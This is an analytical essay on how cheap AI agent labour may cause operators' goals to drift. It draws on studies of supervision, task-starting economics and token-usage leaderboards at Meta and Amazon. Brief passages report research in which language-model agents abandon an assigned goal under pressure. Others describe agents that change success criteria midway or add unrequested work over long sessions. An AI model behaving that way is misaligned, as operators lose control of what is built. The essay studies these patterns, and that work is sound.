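# Human goal drift under cheap AI agent labour

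## What human goal drift is and where it can enter the work

Human goal drift is a change in a person's goals that is caused by how they work and that they would not endorse on reflection. The term applies to operators, the people who start AI agents, direct them and answer for what they do. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Agents now do long tasks cheaply, but their operators have no more attention to give than before. This imbalance is claimed to have three effects: operators start work they have not thought through, lose track of what they wanted, and let agents' output replace their own judgment.

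In an invented but ordinary case, a developer maintains the booking website of a small chain of climbing gyms. Members have complained that they turn up for classes and find no place reserved, and she suspects that confirmation emails go out too late. At nine she asks an agent to speed them up. While it works, she sets a second agent to go through the error logs and a third to update old software libraries. At eleven the second agent reports on the logs and offers to build a dashboard for the errors, and she accepts. The email agent finishes and suggests next steps, including text-message reminders. She accepts those too, since accepting takes only one sentence. By six she has a dashboard, text reminders in two languages, updated libraries and several thousand lines of new code, all of it working, but she has not yet checked whether members now get their places. Nobody at the gyms had asked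 for a dashboard or text messages, and she had never decided that they needed either.

Each of her three conversations is a session, one continuous run of work with an agent. During a session, a language model reads and writes tokens, the units of text, often fragments of words, that providers use to measure and bill AI use. Before it deletes a file or sends a message, an agent may show a permission prompt, a request for the operator to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows one before every action by default, but many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped watching it.

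The tasks that an operator can hand to an agent have quickly grown longer. In February 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. By November the newest models could finish tasks worth about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run agents all day, often in several sessions at once. A single task costs little, but the total can be large. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen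 (2026) put the bill of OpenAI's heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

Agents are weaker at work that requires judging what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Execution has become cheap, but direction, which means choosing goals, specifying and supervising tasks, and judging the results, still falls mostly on the operator.

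### Telling drift from learning

A change of goal counts as human goal drift only if it meets two conditions. First, it must come from the way of working, such as from idle minutes while an agent runs or an offer at the end of a report. If the owner of the gyms rings at noon and asks for a dashboard, the developer's goal changes because of the owner's request, so this isn't drift. Second, the operator must be unwilling to endorse the change on reflection. Without this condition, every change of mind during the work would count as drift.

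Agent goal drift is a different problem. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They gave four language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading firm, such as cutting the portfolio's emissions, then pressured them to pursue a competing one. All four drifted to some degree, though the best model kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

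An operator can drift while every agent does exactly as instructed, as in the gym example. Agents also drift while the operator's goal stays the same, and the two are easy to confuse in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, assigns 56 of 695 cases to accumulated behavioural drift, which covers agents that depart from their intended role or from what the user currently wants. By that definition, an agent that keeps following the morning's instruction is drifting if the user wants something else by the afternoon. Human goal drift concerns a separate question, whether the user's wishes should have changed.

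A change in a person's goal is not enough to show drift, because people often find out what they want by working, and a good operator will sometimes revise an aim. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes human goals as partly latent, meaning that people pursue outcomes they have never put into words and discover some important objectives only through action. It cites a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney, in which people asked to list their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important.

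To test for drift, we therefore have to show the operator the original aim and the reasons for the change, then ask whether they endorse the change. An operator who endorses it has learned something, while one who does not has drifted if the change came from the way of working.

Suppose the agent reading the error logs had found that confirmation emails leave on time but mail providers sort them into spam. The developer drops the work on speed and has the agent repair the sender settings instead. If she were shown her morning note ("members lose their places because confirmations come late") and the finding about spam, she would endorse the switch at once. This is not goal drift, because her purpose is the same even though the task has changed completely.

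The text reminders fail the test. She originally wanted members to get the places they book, but she worked on the reminders because an agent listed them as a next step when she had nothing else to do. If asked, she would probably say that reason didn't justify spending a good part of her afternoon on them while the complaint was still unresolved, even if she likes the feature.

One weakness of the test is that people find it hard to disown finished work. An operator looking at a handsome dashboard may endorse the decision to build it just because it exists, so the question should state what the work required, including whatever the operator left undone. Another weakness is that the test relies on memory. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026), ten people saw an analysis of who had introduced which requirements in their own conversations with AI, and their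 ratings of the two sides' contributions moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, but if people misremember who shaped a goal, their memory of why it changed deserves little trust, so the test needs an aim written down at the start of the work. Many projects lack one, a problem known as intent debt. A researcher doing exploratory work has no narrow aim to depart from, so the comparison has to use the broader aim, which might be no more than finding a question worth a month's effort.

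### The supervisory loop

Engineers faced a similar situation long before language models, when autopilots and industrial robots took over work that people had controlled by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied such systems, called the human's remaining role supervisory control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as five functions: the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors the machine as it works, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. A pilot chooses the route, enters it into the autopilot, watches the instruments, corrects the autopilot or takes over if the aircraft leaves the route, and applies what they learned to the next leg. The functions form a loop, because an intervention can lead to new instructions and the supervisor uses what they learn in the next plan.

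Baum and colleagues argue that effective supervision of AI agents has to happen mostly at the two ends of this loop, in planning and teaching beforehand and in learning afterwards, because close monitoring defeats the purpose of handing the work over and people do it badly for long stretches anyway. They add that Sheridan had in mind physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as a plane whose pilot knows where the runway is. An autopilot also doesn't propose new destinations at the end of a flight, whereas an AI agent may finish a task by suggesting more.

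Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well the scheme fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers each spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, using their usual agents and thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise their agents. The researchers used the diagrams and recordings to rebuild Sheridan's loop as seven stages.

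| Stage | What the developer does | Sheridan's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goal, limits and success criteria in words the agent can act on | Plan, and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | None |
| Review | Compares the finished work with the intent | Part of Monitor |
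| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct the work | Teach, after Intervene |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Intervene |
| Update assets (optional) | Writes lessons into files that guide later sessions | Learn |

Two of the differences matter for goal drift. The first is that operators now spend time waiting. Sheridan's supervisor stays with the machine, whereas these developers left their agents alone for long periods, and some watched videos while others ran more agents. The second is that the lesson from a session now goes into an instruction file for the agent, whereas Sheridan's supervisor comes away with a better understanding. The next session may well run better because of the file, even if the operator has understood nothing more.

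Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 discussion threads from three Reddit forums for developers, posted between May and August 2026, and found three demands that ran across the stages. Developers had to keep the agent's work in line with their intent, hold the code to a higher standard than just working, and keep understanding code they had not written. Intent needed attention at almost every stage. Developers set boundaries in the plan, watched for agents that changed the criteria midway, checked the result for extra work, and pushed back when they found it. Correcting the agent could make matters worse, and one developer complained of "scope drift over long sessions" because the agent built on its own earlier assumptions. Another treated any addition outside the plan as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own". That rule would have prevented the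 text reminders if the developer had applied it to her own additions as well as the agent's.

The threads can't be used to estimate how common these demands are, because a language model ranked the discussions by how much they contained about supervision and the researchers read the top of the list. The sample therefore favours people who think a lot about supervision. The demand about intent also treats the developer's plan as fixed and measures the agent against it, but human goal drift begins when the plan itself changes.

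### Where the three claims enter

Unreflective starting enters the work just before the plan stage and again during the wait stage. One of the 19 developers said, "while waiting I go on to another round of planning and instructing". This may be sensible, since cheaper execution makes more tasks worth doing. Evidence of unreflective starting would therefore have to show that the additional tasks are worse chosen. A good experiment would randomly give some operators cheaper or faster agents, have all operators note before each session why they were starting it, and ask them some weeks later which tasks they would start again. If the operators with cheaper or faster agents would start a smaller share of their tasks again, that would support the claim that such agents lead people to start tasks unreflectively.

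Loss of clear intent can build up as work cycles through the plan, review and teach stages. A written plan leaves gaps, which the agent fills with guesses. A participant in the study by Park and colleagues said that the gaps "only become visible" at the review stage. The operator can then restore the original intent or quietly adopt the guess, and after several rounds it may be hard to tell which requirements originally came from the operator. To detect this, researchers would ask operators to state their goal at the start, middle and end without looking at their earlier answers, then compare the statements with each other and with what the agent built. Researchers would still need to apply the endorsement test, since the last statement may simply be the best one.

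Deferred judgment can enter during monitoring and review, and at every permission prompt in between. The nearest established finding is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking other evidence. Deferred judgment is the easiest of the three claims to study, because an experimenter can plant a fault in an agent's work and count how many operators find it, or ask for the operator's own verdict before revealing the agent's. Its effects are somewhat more serious at the update stage, because a wrong judgment that the operator accepts into an instruction file shapes every later session.

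Most of the available studies measure workload, checking or understanding, so their relevance to goal drift has to be inferred. They bear most directly on the claim about judgment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reviewed the literature on human oversight before interviewing 17 developers, and found most of that literature either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Molinaro and colleagues make a similar complaint about studies of AI's value, which centre on the volume of output, the time saved or the quality of predefined tasks. Predefined tasks are poorly suited to studying goals because the experimenter has already chosen the goal and the participant has little opportunity to depart from it. Even Park and colleagues accepted only developers who could bring a task with a clearly defined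 goal, which was reasonable for their purpose but excluded much of the behaviour in question here.

Usage logs contain evidence of changing goals. Anthropic attributed 5% of a sample of 500,000 Claude Code interruptions to users who wanted to change the requirements mid-task. Presumably some of those users had learned something and others had been distracted, but the log entries look the same in both cases.

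The study by Kim and colleagues comes closer than most because it measures goals themselves. They took 638 publicly available conversations between people and chatbots, split each goal into small checkable requirements, and traced who had introduced or prompted each one. People did 75 to 89% of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task. The models' share grew as goals became more specific, and in data analysis the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. This suggests that people keep control of the overall direction but lose some control over the details, which is a milder effect than the claim about lost intent would predict.

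Their comparison with agents is further evidence against the claim. In academic writing, the chatbots contributed 33% of the requirements and the agents 5%; in data analysis the figures were 47% and 6%, and in planning 38% and 18%. But the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Tracing requirements through dialogue may also miss choices that an agent makes without stating them as it works.

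Kim and colleagues also examined 30 requirements that users had added themselves under some influence from the AI. In 60% of them, the trigger was work the AI had just delivered. People saw the output and wanted something more, which fits the day at the gyms rather well. Public logs can't show whether they would still have endorsed the addition the next morning.

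## Why cheaper execution leads people to start more work

An operator who looks at finished work and wants something more has to decide whether the addition is worth starting. In principle the rule is simple. A task is worth starting if its value, V, exceeds the cost of executing it, E, plus what it costs the operator to direct and review it, R:

V > E + R

Agents have reduced E a great deal but R less, because somebody still has to say what they want and check whether they got it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

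### The starting threshold

Suppose an operator has 100 possible tasks. The least valuable is worth one minute of the operator's time, the next is worth two, and so on up to 100. Each takes 20 minutes to direct and review. If execution takes another 60 minutes, only the 20 tasks worth more than 80 minutes are worth starting. When an agent cuts execution to 5 minutes, the threshold falls to 25 minutes and 75 tasks are worth starting.

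Now suppose the operator forgets about review when deciding whether to start a task. This is an easy mistake, because most of the review comes later. Counting only execution, every task worth more than 5 minutes looks attractive, so the operator starts 95. The extra 20 tasks are worth 310 minutes altogether but take 500, a loss of 190 minutes.

| Execution cost | Does the operator count R? | Tasks started | Review time (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
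|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | 20 | 400 | 210 |
| 5 | Yes | 75 | 1,500 | 2,850 |
| 5 | No | 95 | 1,900 | 2,660 |

An operator who ignores review still ends up 2,450 minutes better off than before using the agent. On these numbers, starting a lot more work is clearly the right response to having the agent, and starting somewhat too much is a small error.

Limited working hours reduce the number of tasks an operator should start. If E and R both come out of the operator's own time, the original 20 tasks took 1,600 minutes, a little over three working days. The 75 tasks would take 1,875 minutes and the 95 would take 2,375. An operator who still has only 1,600 minutes can fit in 64 tasks at 25 minutes each, and should pick the 64 most valuable, for a net gain of 2,784 minutes. A task worth 30 minutes now passes the test V > E + R but still should not be started, because it would displace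 a more valuable one. Starting more work is therefore rational only until the next task is worth less than E + R or the hours run out, whichever comes first. The limit on how many agents a person can follow at once may make that point come sooner.

Limited hours also make the order of tasks important. An operator who fills the 1,600 minutes by picking at random from the 95 tasks that look attractive gains 1,792 minutes on average, 992 fewer than with the best choice. In this example, failing to rank tasks loses about five times as much as setting the threshold too low and accepting the 20 bad tasks.

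Even an operator who forgets nothing can leave out part of R, because it falls on a colleague. If a colleague does half of the directing and reviewing, the operator's own threshold is 15 minutes, and they start 85 tasks. Nine of those take more of the two people's combined time than they are worth. There is some evidence that agents do shift work onto colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 412 employees at JetBrains, which makes tools for software developers. Of the 299 who answered a question about it, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads reported it more often than others.

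### What high execution cost used to do

Long execution times kept small tasks off the list and also made most ranking unnecessary. When execution took 60 minutes, every task that passed the threshold was worth between 81 and 100 minutes, so an operator could choose carelessly among them and lose little. When it takes 5 minutes, a task that passes may be worth 26 minutes or 100. Both are equally easy to start, so the operator has to rank tasks deliberately.

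The effort once needed to build something also gave people time to reconsider. A developer who needs a free day for a project usually has to wait for one, and may realize in the meantime that nobody wants the result. The developer at the climbing gyms read the offer of text reminders and accepted it in one sentence a few seconds later.

Many tasks also required persuading someone else to help. If the developer had needed a colleague to build her dashboard, the colleague would probably have asked who was going to look at it. An agent may ask about colours and chart types, but it rarely asks whether the dashboard is worth building.

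These obstacles blocked good work as well as bad. Few people will argue in a meeting for spending a day fixing a slightly annoying script, even if the fix would save more than a day by the end of the year. The obstacles' effect is also hard to measure, because people seldom record the projects they decide against. Two experiments on human tendencies suggest what may happen without these obstacles, but only by analogy, since neither involved AI.

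Adams, Converse and colleagues, in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), gave participants a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner, and asked them to make it strong enough to hold a brick above a small figure. Participants earned a dollar if they succeeded and paid ten cents for each block they added. The best solution was to remove the corner block so that the roof sat directly on the layer below. Of the participants told just the price of adding blocks, only 41% removed the corner block, compared with 61% of those also told that removing blocks was free. In other experiments, participants missed such solutions more often when they had to do a second task at the same time.

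An operator's first ideas are also likely to be additions, and an agent makes additions easy to build. The developer might have helped members more by deleting a confusing step from the booking process, but every next step she accepted was something new to build. The analogy is loose in one respect, because the Lego builders had to solve a fixed problem, while an operator can also leave things alone.

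In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), Zhu, Yang and Hsee had participants choose between two tasks of similar length, one of which paid less but was available for a shorter time. Both periods left ample time to do the work, so the shorter one was no good reason to choose the worse-paid task. Participants were still more likely to choose that task than when both were available for the same time. The effect weakened when the researchers drew attention to the payoffs.

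An agent that has finished its job and is waiting for a reply attracts attention in a somewhat similar way, because it is visible on the screen, while the members' complaint about lost places has no deadline. Unlike the participants, however, people working with agents sometimes have a good reason to respond to the agent first, since an idle agent does no work and a reply may take ten seconds.

### Eight months at one company

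Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, studied these decisions at an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels, and interviewed more than 40 people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Ye told the business school in an interview that the project began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. *Harvard Business Review* published their early findings in February 2026 as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

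The researchers found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. The researchers called this "intensification" and described three forms of it.

In task expansion, people took on work that had belonged to their colleagues. Designers and product managers wrote code, researchers did some of the engineering, and staff in many roles tried things they would once have outsourced, put off or avoided. Employees described this as "just trying things", but together the trials widened their jobs. They also made more work for engineers, who coached colleagues and finished their half-complete code, often after informal requests in chat or at someone's desk. The person starting a task doesn't count this extra work because somebody else does it.

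The boundary between work and rest also weakened. People wrote prompts over lunch, in meetings or while a file was loading, and some sent a last prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Because sending a prompt feels more like chatting than starting a task, they hardly noticed they were working. Some employees realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

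The third form was multitasking. Employees wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, or ran several agents side by side. They also revived long-deferred tasks, since AI could handle them in the background. The threshold model predicts this revival, because tasks worth between 25 and 80 minutes become worth doing once agents do the execution. But a task may have stayed on the list for a year because it took too long or because nobody needed it. An agent makes the task worth doing only in the first case, so the operator has to remember which reason applied.

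No manager had ordered the extra work, which makes it more plausible that cheaper execution caused it. But expectations rose as a faster pace became visible and normal. Ye described to Counts a cycle in which extra effort gradually becomes the standard, which then pushes people to take on more. Some of the later work may therefore have been a response to pressure from others. Leaderboards that rank staff by AI usage are a more direct form of pressure.

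The study gives good support to the claim that people start more work when AI makes starting easy, but much less to the claim that they start work they have not thought through. The researchers had no comparison group, and they did not report how many tasks people started or estimate what the tasks were worth. The finding closest to the endorsement test is a contrast that surprised Ye. People spoke of momentum and new ability while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Those feelings are about the total load, and a person can regret a crowded month and still endorse every task in it, particularly if each one was small.

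Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he recognised the article's pattern in his own work. He often had two or three projects running at once and felt mentally drained after an hour or two. He also mentioned people who were losing sleep because they could not resist building another feature with "just one more prompt". If they wished in the morning that they had gone to bed, they would meet both conditions for human goal drift. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a handful of people, but a study of drift ought to look for such cases.

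### How much of the work is new

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model. Their examples included scaling up projects, tedious but useful documentation and testing, exploratory work, and "nice-to-haves" such as interactive dashboards.

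One person said that Claude reduced the energy they needed to want to start on a problem, which made them willing to tackle "so many additional things". Another said they now took 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude instead of to colleagues. This may save everyone time, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to question the project.

The 27% is a rough figure because nobody can observe what these people would have done without Claude, and the respondents were identifiable employees of the company that sells it. Enthusiasts were also probably more likely to take part. Anthropic separately used a classifier to sort internal Claude Code sessions by type of task, which does not rely on respondents' memory. The classifier labelled 8.6% of tasks as "papercut" fixes, meaning minor repairs and conveniences that people would normally put off.

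In the threshold example, 55 of the 75 worthwhile tasks are new, nearly three-quarters. The staff's estimate is far lower, though it refers to a share of work rather than a number of tasks. One reason may be that execution was not yet as cheap by the summer of 2025 as it is in the example. Another is that real employees have assigned duties and can't start every task that passes a threshold.

*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on open-ended interviews with a much wider group of about 81,000 Claude users. Of those who mentioned an effect on their productivity, 48% said they could do new things and 40% said they could work faster. A delivery driver was starting an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music application. These people may have wanted to do such things for years, in which case the agent let them act on an old goal rather than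 giving them a new one.

In a later survey, linked to usage data from May and June 2026, Anthropic found that 82% of about 9,700 respondents reported gains in scope and 86% reported gains in speed. The difference between 48% and 82% isn't evidence of a trend, because the 48% figure depends on what people happened to mention in an interview. Both groups consist of Claude users who agreed to take part, so neither is representative. Both figures also count wider scope as a gain, so they can't show how often the new work was a poor use of time.

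In the JetBrains survey, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 44 descriptions by technical staff of work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. Some descriptions fell into several groups: 36% involved an unfamiliar codebase, language or field, 25% were tasks the person would otherwise have deferred or handed to someone else, 23% were prototypes and experiments, and 20% were internal tools. Only one of the 44 people said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

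The evidence on whether operators forget about R is mixed. The Anthropic staff seem to have considered it. They preferred to delegate work that they could easily check, and one praised Claude for tasks "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another did not use Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes by hand. They were correctly applying something very like the threshold rule.

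At JetBrains, by contrast, 18% of the answers about what had used up time mentioned checking output, and one respondent observed that prompting and reviewing can take longer than the agent saves. Such a person has learned the size of R from experience. Most people may learn it this way, which would lead them to start too many tasks at first and fewer later. But each new model may also change both R and the effort of execution, so people could have to learn it again.

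### When the new work is worth doing

A strong argument against worrying about the extra work is that much of it should have been done long ago. Suppose a badly written script wastes one minute of an employee's time every working day, and the employee will use it for another three months. Fixing it would save about an hour, so the repair is worthwhile if it takes 25 minutes but not if it takes 80. An organisation may have hundreds of small faults like this that used to take too long to fix, and its staff are right to start fixing them once the repairs take less time than they save.

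Experiments are similar, except that most of them fail. An experiment with a one-in-ten chance of saving 500 minutes saves 50 minutes on average, so it is worth running if it takes 25 minutes but not if it takes 80. In the gym example, searching the error logs was such an experiment. If it had revealed that confirmation emails were going to spam, it would have been worth more than everything else the developer did that day. An operator who now starts many more projects and abandons most of them may therefore be acting sensibly.

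Neither new work nor abandoned work is in itself drift, so researchers need to know what happened to the output to separate worthwhile additions from drift. They could check whether anyone uses a new tool a month after it is finished, whether a team accepts a code change and later reverses it, and whether an experiment changed a decision. They would also need to know which more valuable task the new work delayed. Each measure can mislead on its own, since a failed experiment may have been worth running and people can use a dashboard every day without learning anything from it.

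In the JetBrains survey, published in 2026, technical staff listed the kinds of value that the week's agent-assisted tasks had created, and 59% named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". Some of these experiments may still do so, and asking the same people again after three months could show how many had.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared five weeks of token use by 404 JetBrains engineers with the engineers' commits, which are recorded changes to code. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. The researchers estimated that up to about two-fifths of token use did not vary with commits. This upper limit includes the fixed token overhead of using an agent and some use that accompanied code written by hand. Their lower limit of 3% counts only weeks of above-median use with no commits. The share of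 tokens spent on work that leaves no trace in the code could be anywhere between the two, and that work would include useful design and research as well as waste.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked work up to the point of acceptance among 802 developers at a business software company, whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The target could also have raised output, but output rose mainly after individual developers began using AI, and hardly at all when the officer announced the target.

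The share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell only from 91% to 85%. On these figures, about four in five of the additional requests were merged, while unmerged requests rose from about two to between six and seven per developer each month. The rate at which developers reversed merged changes stayed flat. So the company kept most of the extra work, which counts against the idea that people mainly produced waste. But the load on each reviewer doubled and the company moved much of its reviewing to automated tools, so a merge in 2026 may be weaker evidence of quality than one in 2025.

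There is some evidence that developers used AI to catch up on neglected repairs. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features, although the researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or with faults in code that AI had recently written. However, developers who took up AI raised their output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. If they had mainly been clearing a backlog of old repairs, one would expect more of the growth in the older code, though the agents may have been worse at working with it.

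He et al. caution that their checks do not show the value of the added code. Their data do not distinguish a merged feature that no customer uses from one that customers had long requested. To tell them apart, researchers would need usage records and each developer's reason for starting the work, written down before an agent made it easy to begin.

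## When AI usage becomes a target in itself

The employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study took on more work without being told to. At several large technology companies in early 2026, staff had a more direct reason to run agents, because their employers or colleagues were counting the tokens they used. Some responded by using as many tokens as they could, which became known as tokenmaxxing.

A company that counts tokens usually wants something else, such as better software, but tokens are easier to count. Counting them works as long as tokens and useful work rise together. Suppose five developers each use a million tokens per task and finish 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tasks in a week. Ranking them by tokens gives the same order as ranking them by finished tasks. Then a manager publishes the ranking. The next week everyone finishes as many tasks as before, but the developer in last place also leaves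 an agent running on something useless, which uses 20 million tokens. That developer now ranks first with 22 million, and the team's total has risen from 30 million to 50 million. A manager who looks only at tokens would conclude that productive use of AI had grown by two-thirds, although the team still finished 30 tasks.

### Goal displacement and Goodhart's law

In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how means can replace ends. A bureaucracy works well only if its officials follow the rules reliably. To ensure this, it instils somewhat more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward this devotion. In time, officials come to value following the rules for its own sake, which Merton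 called the displacement of goals.

The displacement does harm in cases the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials said Balchen could not receive his citizenship papers because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. Merton describes the officials as sincere, and he thought people in their position seldom fully realise that anything has gone wrong.

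Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, which they thought would be easier to manage. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with total money incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it "for control purposes".

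In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that he meant the law as a humorous throwaway line and based it on limited observation. The better-known wording is Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart gives two reasons why this happens. The people the authorities are trying to control change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation that they have noticed. Discussions of tokenmaxxing focus on employees, but managers' incentives probably matter too, because a manager who has promised high AI adoption has little to gain from asking what the tokens were for.

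### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a dashboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, that tracked the token use of the company's more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The technology news site The Information revealed it on 6 April 2026. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, around 400 times the mean.

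The dashboard came down two days after the news broke. A notice on it said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had removed it without the company asking. Meta also had an official interest in AI use. It ran a separate token dashboard for software engineers and counted AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore (2026), *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*.

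Nobody outside Meta knows what the tokens cost. Munis priced them at $5 per million, which puts the top user's bill at more than $1.4 million. At that rate, all 60 trillion would cost about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, puts the total at $900 million at Anthropic's listed prices, but thinks a discount could reduce it to little more than $100 million.

Amazon had set a goal that more than 80% of its developers should use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. On 12 May the *Financial Times* reported that some employees were automating unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to raise their token counts. Amazon officially said the counts would not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper, "Managers are looking at it" (The Decoder, *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game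 internal AI leaderboards*).

Amazon shut down a leaderboard called KiroRank on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, published by heise, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but had added to the company's costs. He asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The internal announcement instead said the leaderboard was closing because it had achieved its aim of making people aware of the tools.

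Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) adds Amazon's statement that employees built KiroRank as a beta project without formal approval. Amazon also said that it neither requires teams to use AI nor treats usage as a performance metric. Yet one employee described inflating their ranking after being told in a performance review that they used AI too little. Both accounts could be true if a manager raised AI usage in the review despite company policy. A policy of excluding usage from reviews therefore gives employees little protection while managers can still see the figures.

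Some employees cared less about winning than about not standing out. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they inflated their token count so that nobody would think they used too little AI. They asked an agent questions the documentation already answered, and waited ten times as long for the reply. They also had it prototype features they never intended to build, then threw the results away. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Engineers could also look up what colleagues had spent, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If enough people do that, the average keeps rising even though nobody is trying to come first.

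### From minimums to caps

By June 2026, several companies had begun to limit the AI use they had recently encouraged. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) names Meta, Uber and AT&T among them. Uber had spent its annual AI coding budget by April, and it limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool (Zhang, 2026, *From Token Race to Token Throttling*, in Chinese). In August, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reported that Microsoft had also introduced limits.

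In October, a leaked memo from the consulting firm Accenture described a policy of funding Claude centrally up to $29 per person per month and charging anything more to a project budget. Waterschoot (2026) notes in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* that Accenture denied this was a firm limit. Other companies saw no need to change. Zhang reports that the software company Databricks still had no cap on its engineers' AI budgets, and that Box had never had a leaderboard to remove.

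All of this concerns a small group of heavy spenders. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. The figure in the title is for the top 1% of firms, compared with $11.38 for the median firm.

A spending cap limits the cost of pointless work but does not make anyone ask what the work is for. Under Uber's limit, an employee could still spend $1,500 a month on useless work, while a colleague whose agents do valuable work would have to stop at the same amount. Low spending can also become a target, and people would then skip worthwhile tasks to meet it.

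Amazon has changed its measure to "normalised deployments", which heise describes as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is closer to what the company wants, since deployed code has at least gone into service. Developers might still split one change into several deployments, unless the normalisation corrects for that. A direct measure of success would be better.

### Whose goals moved

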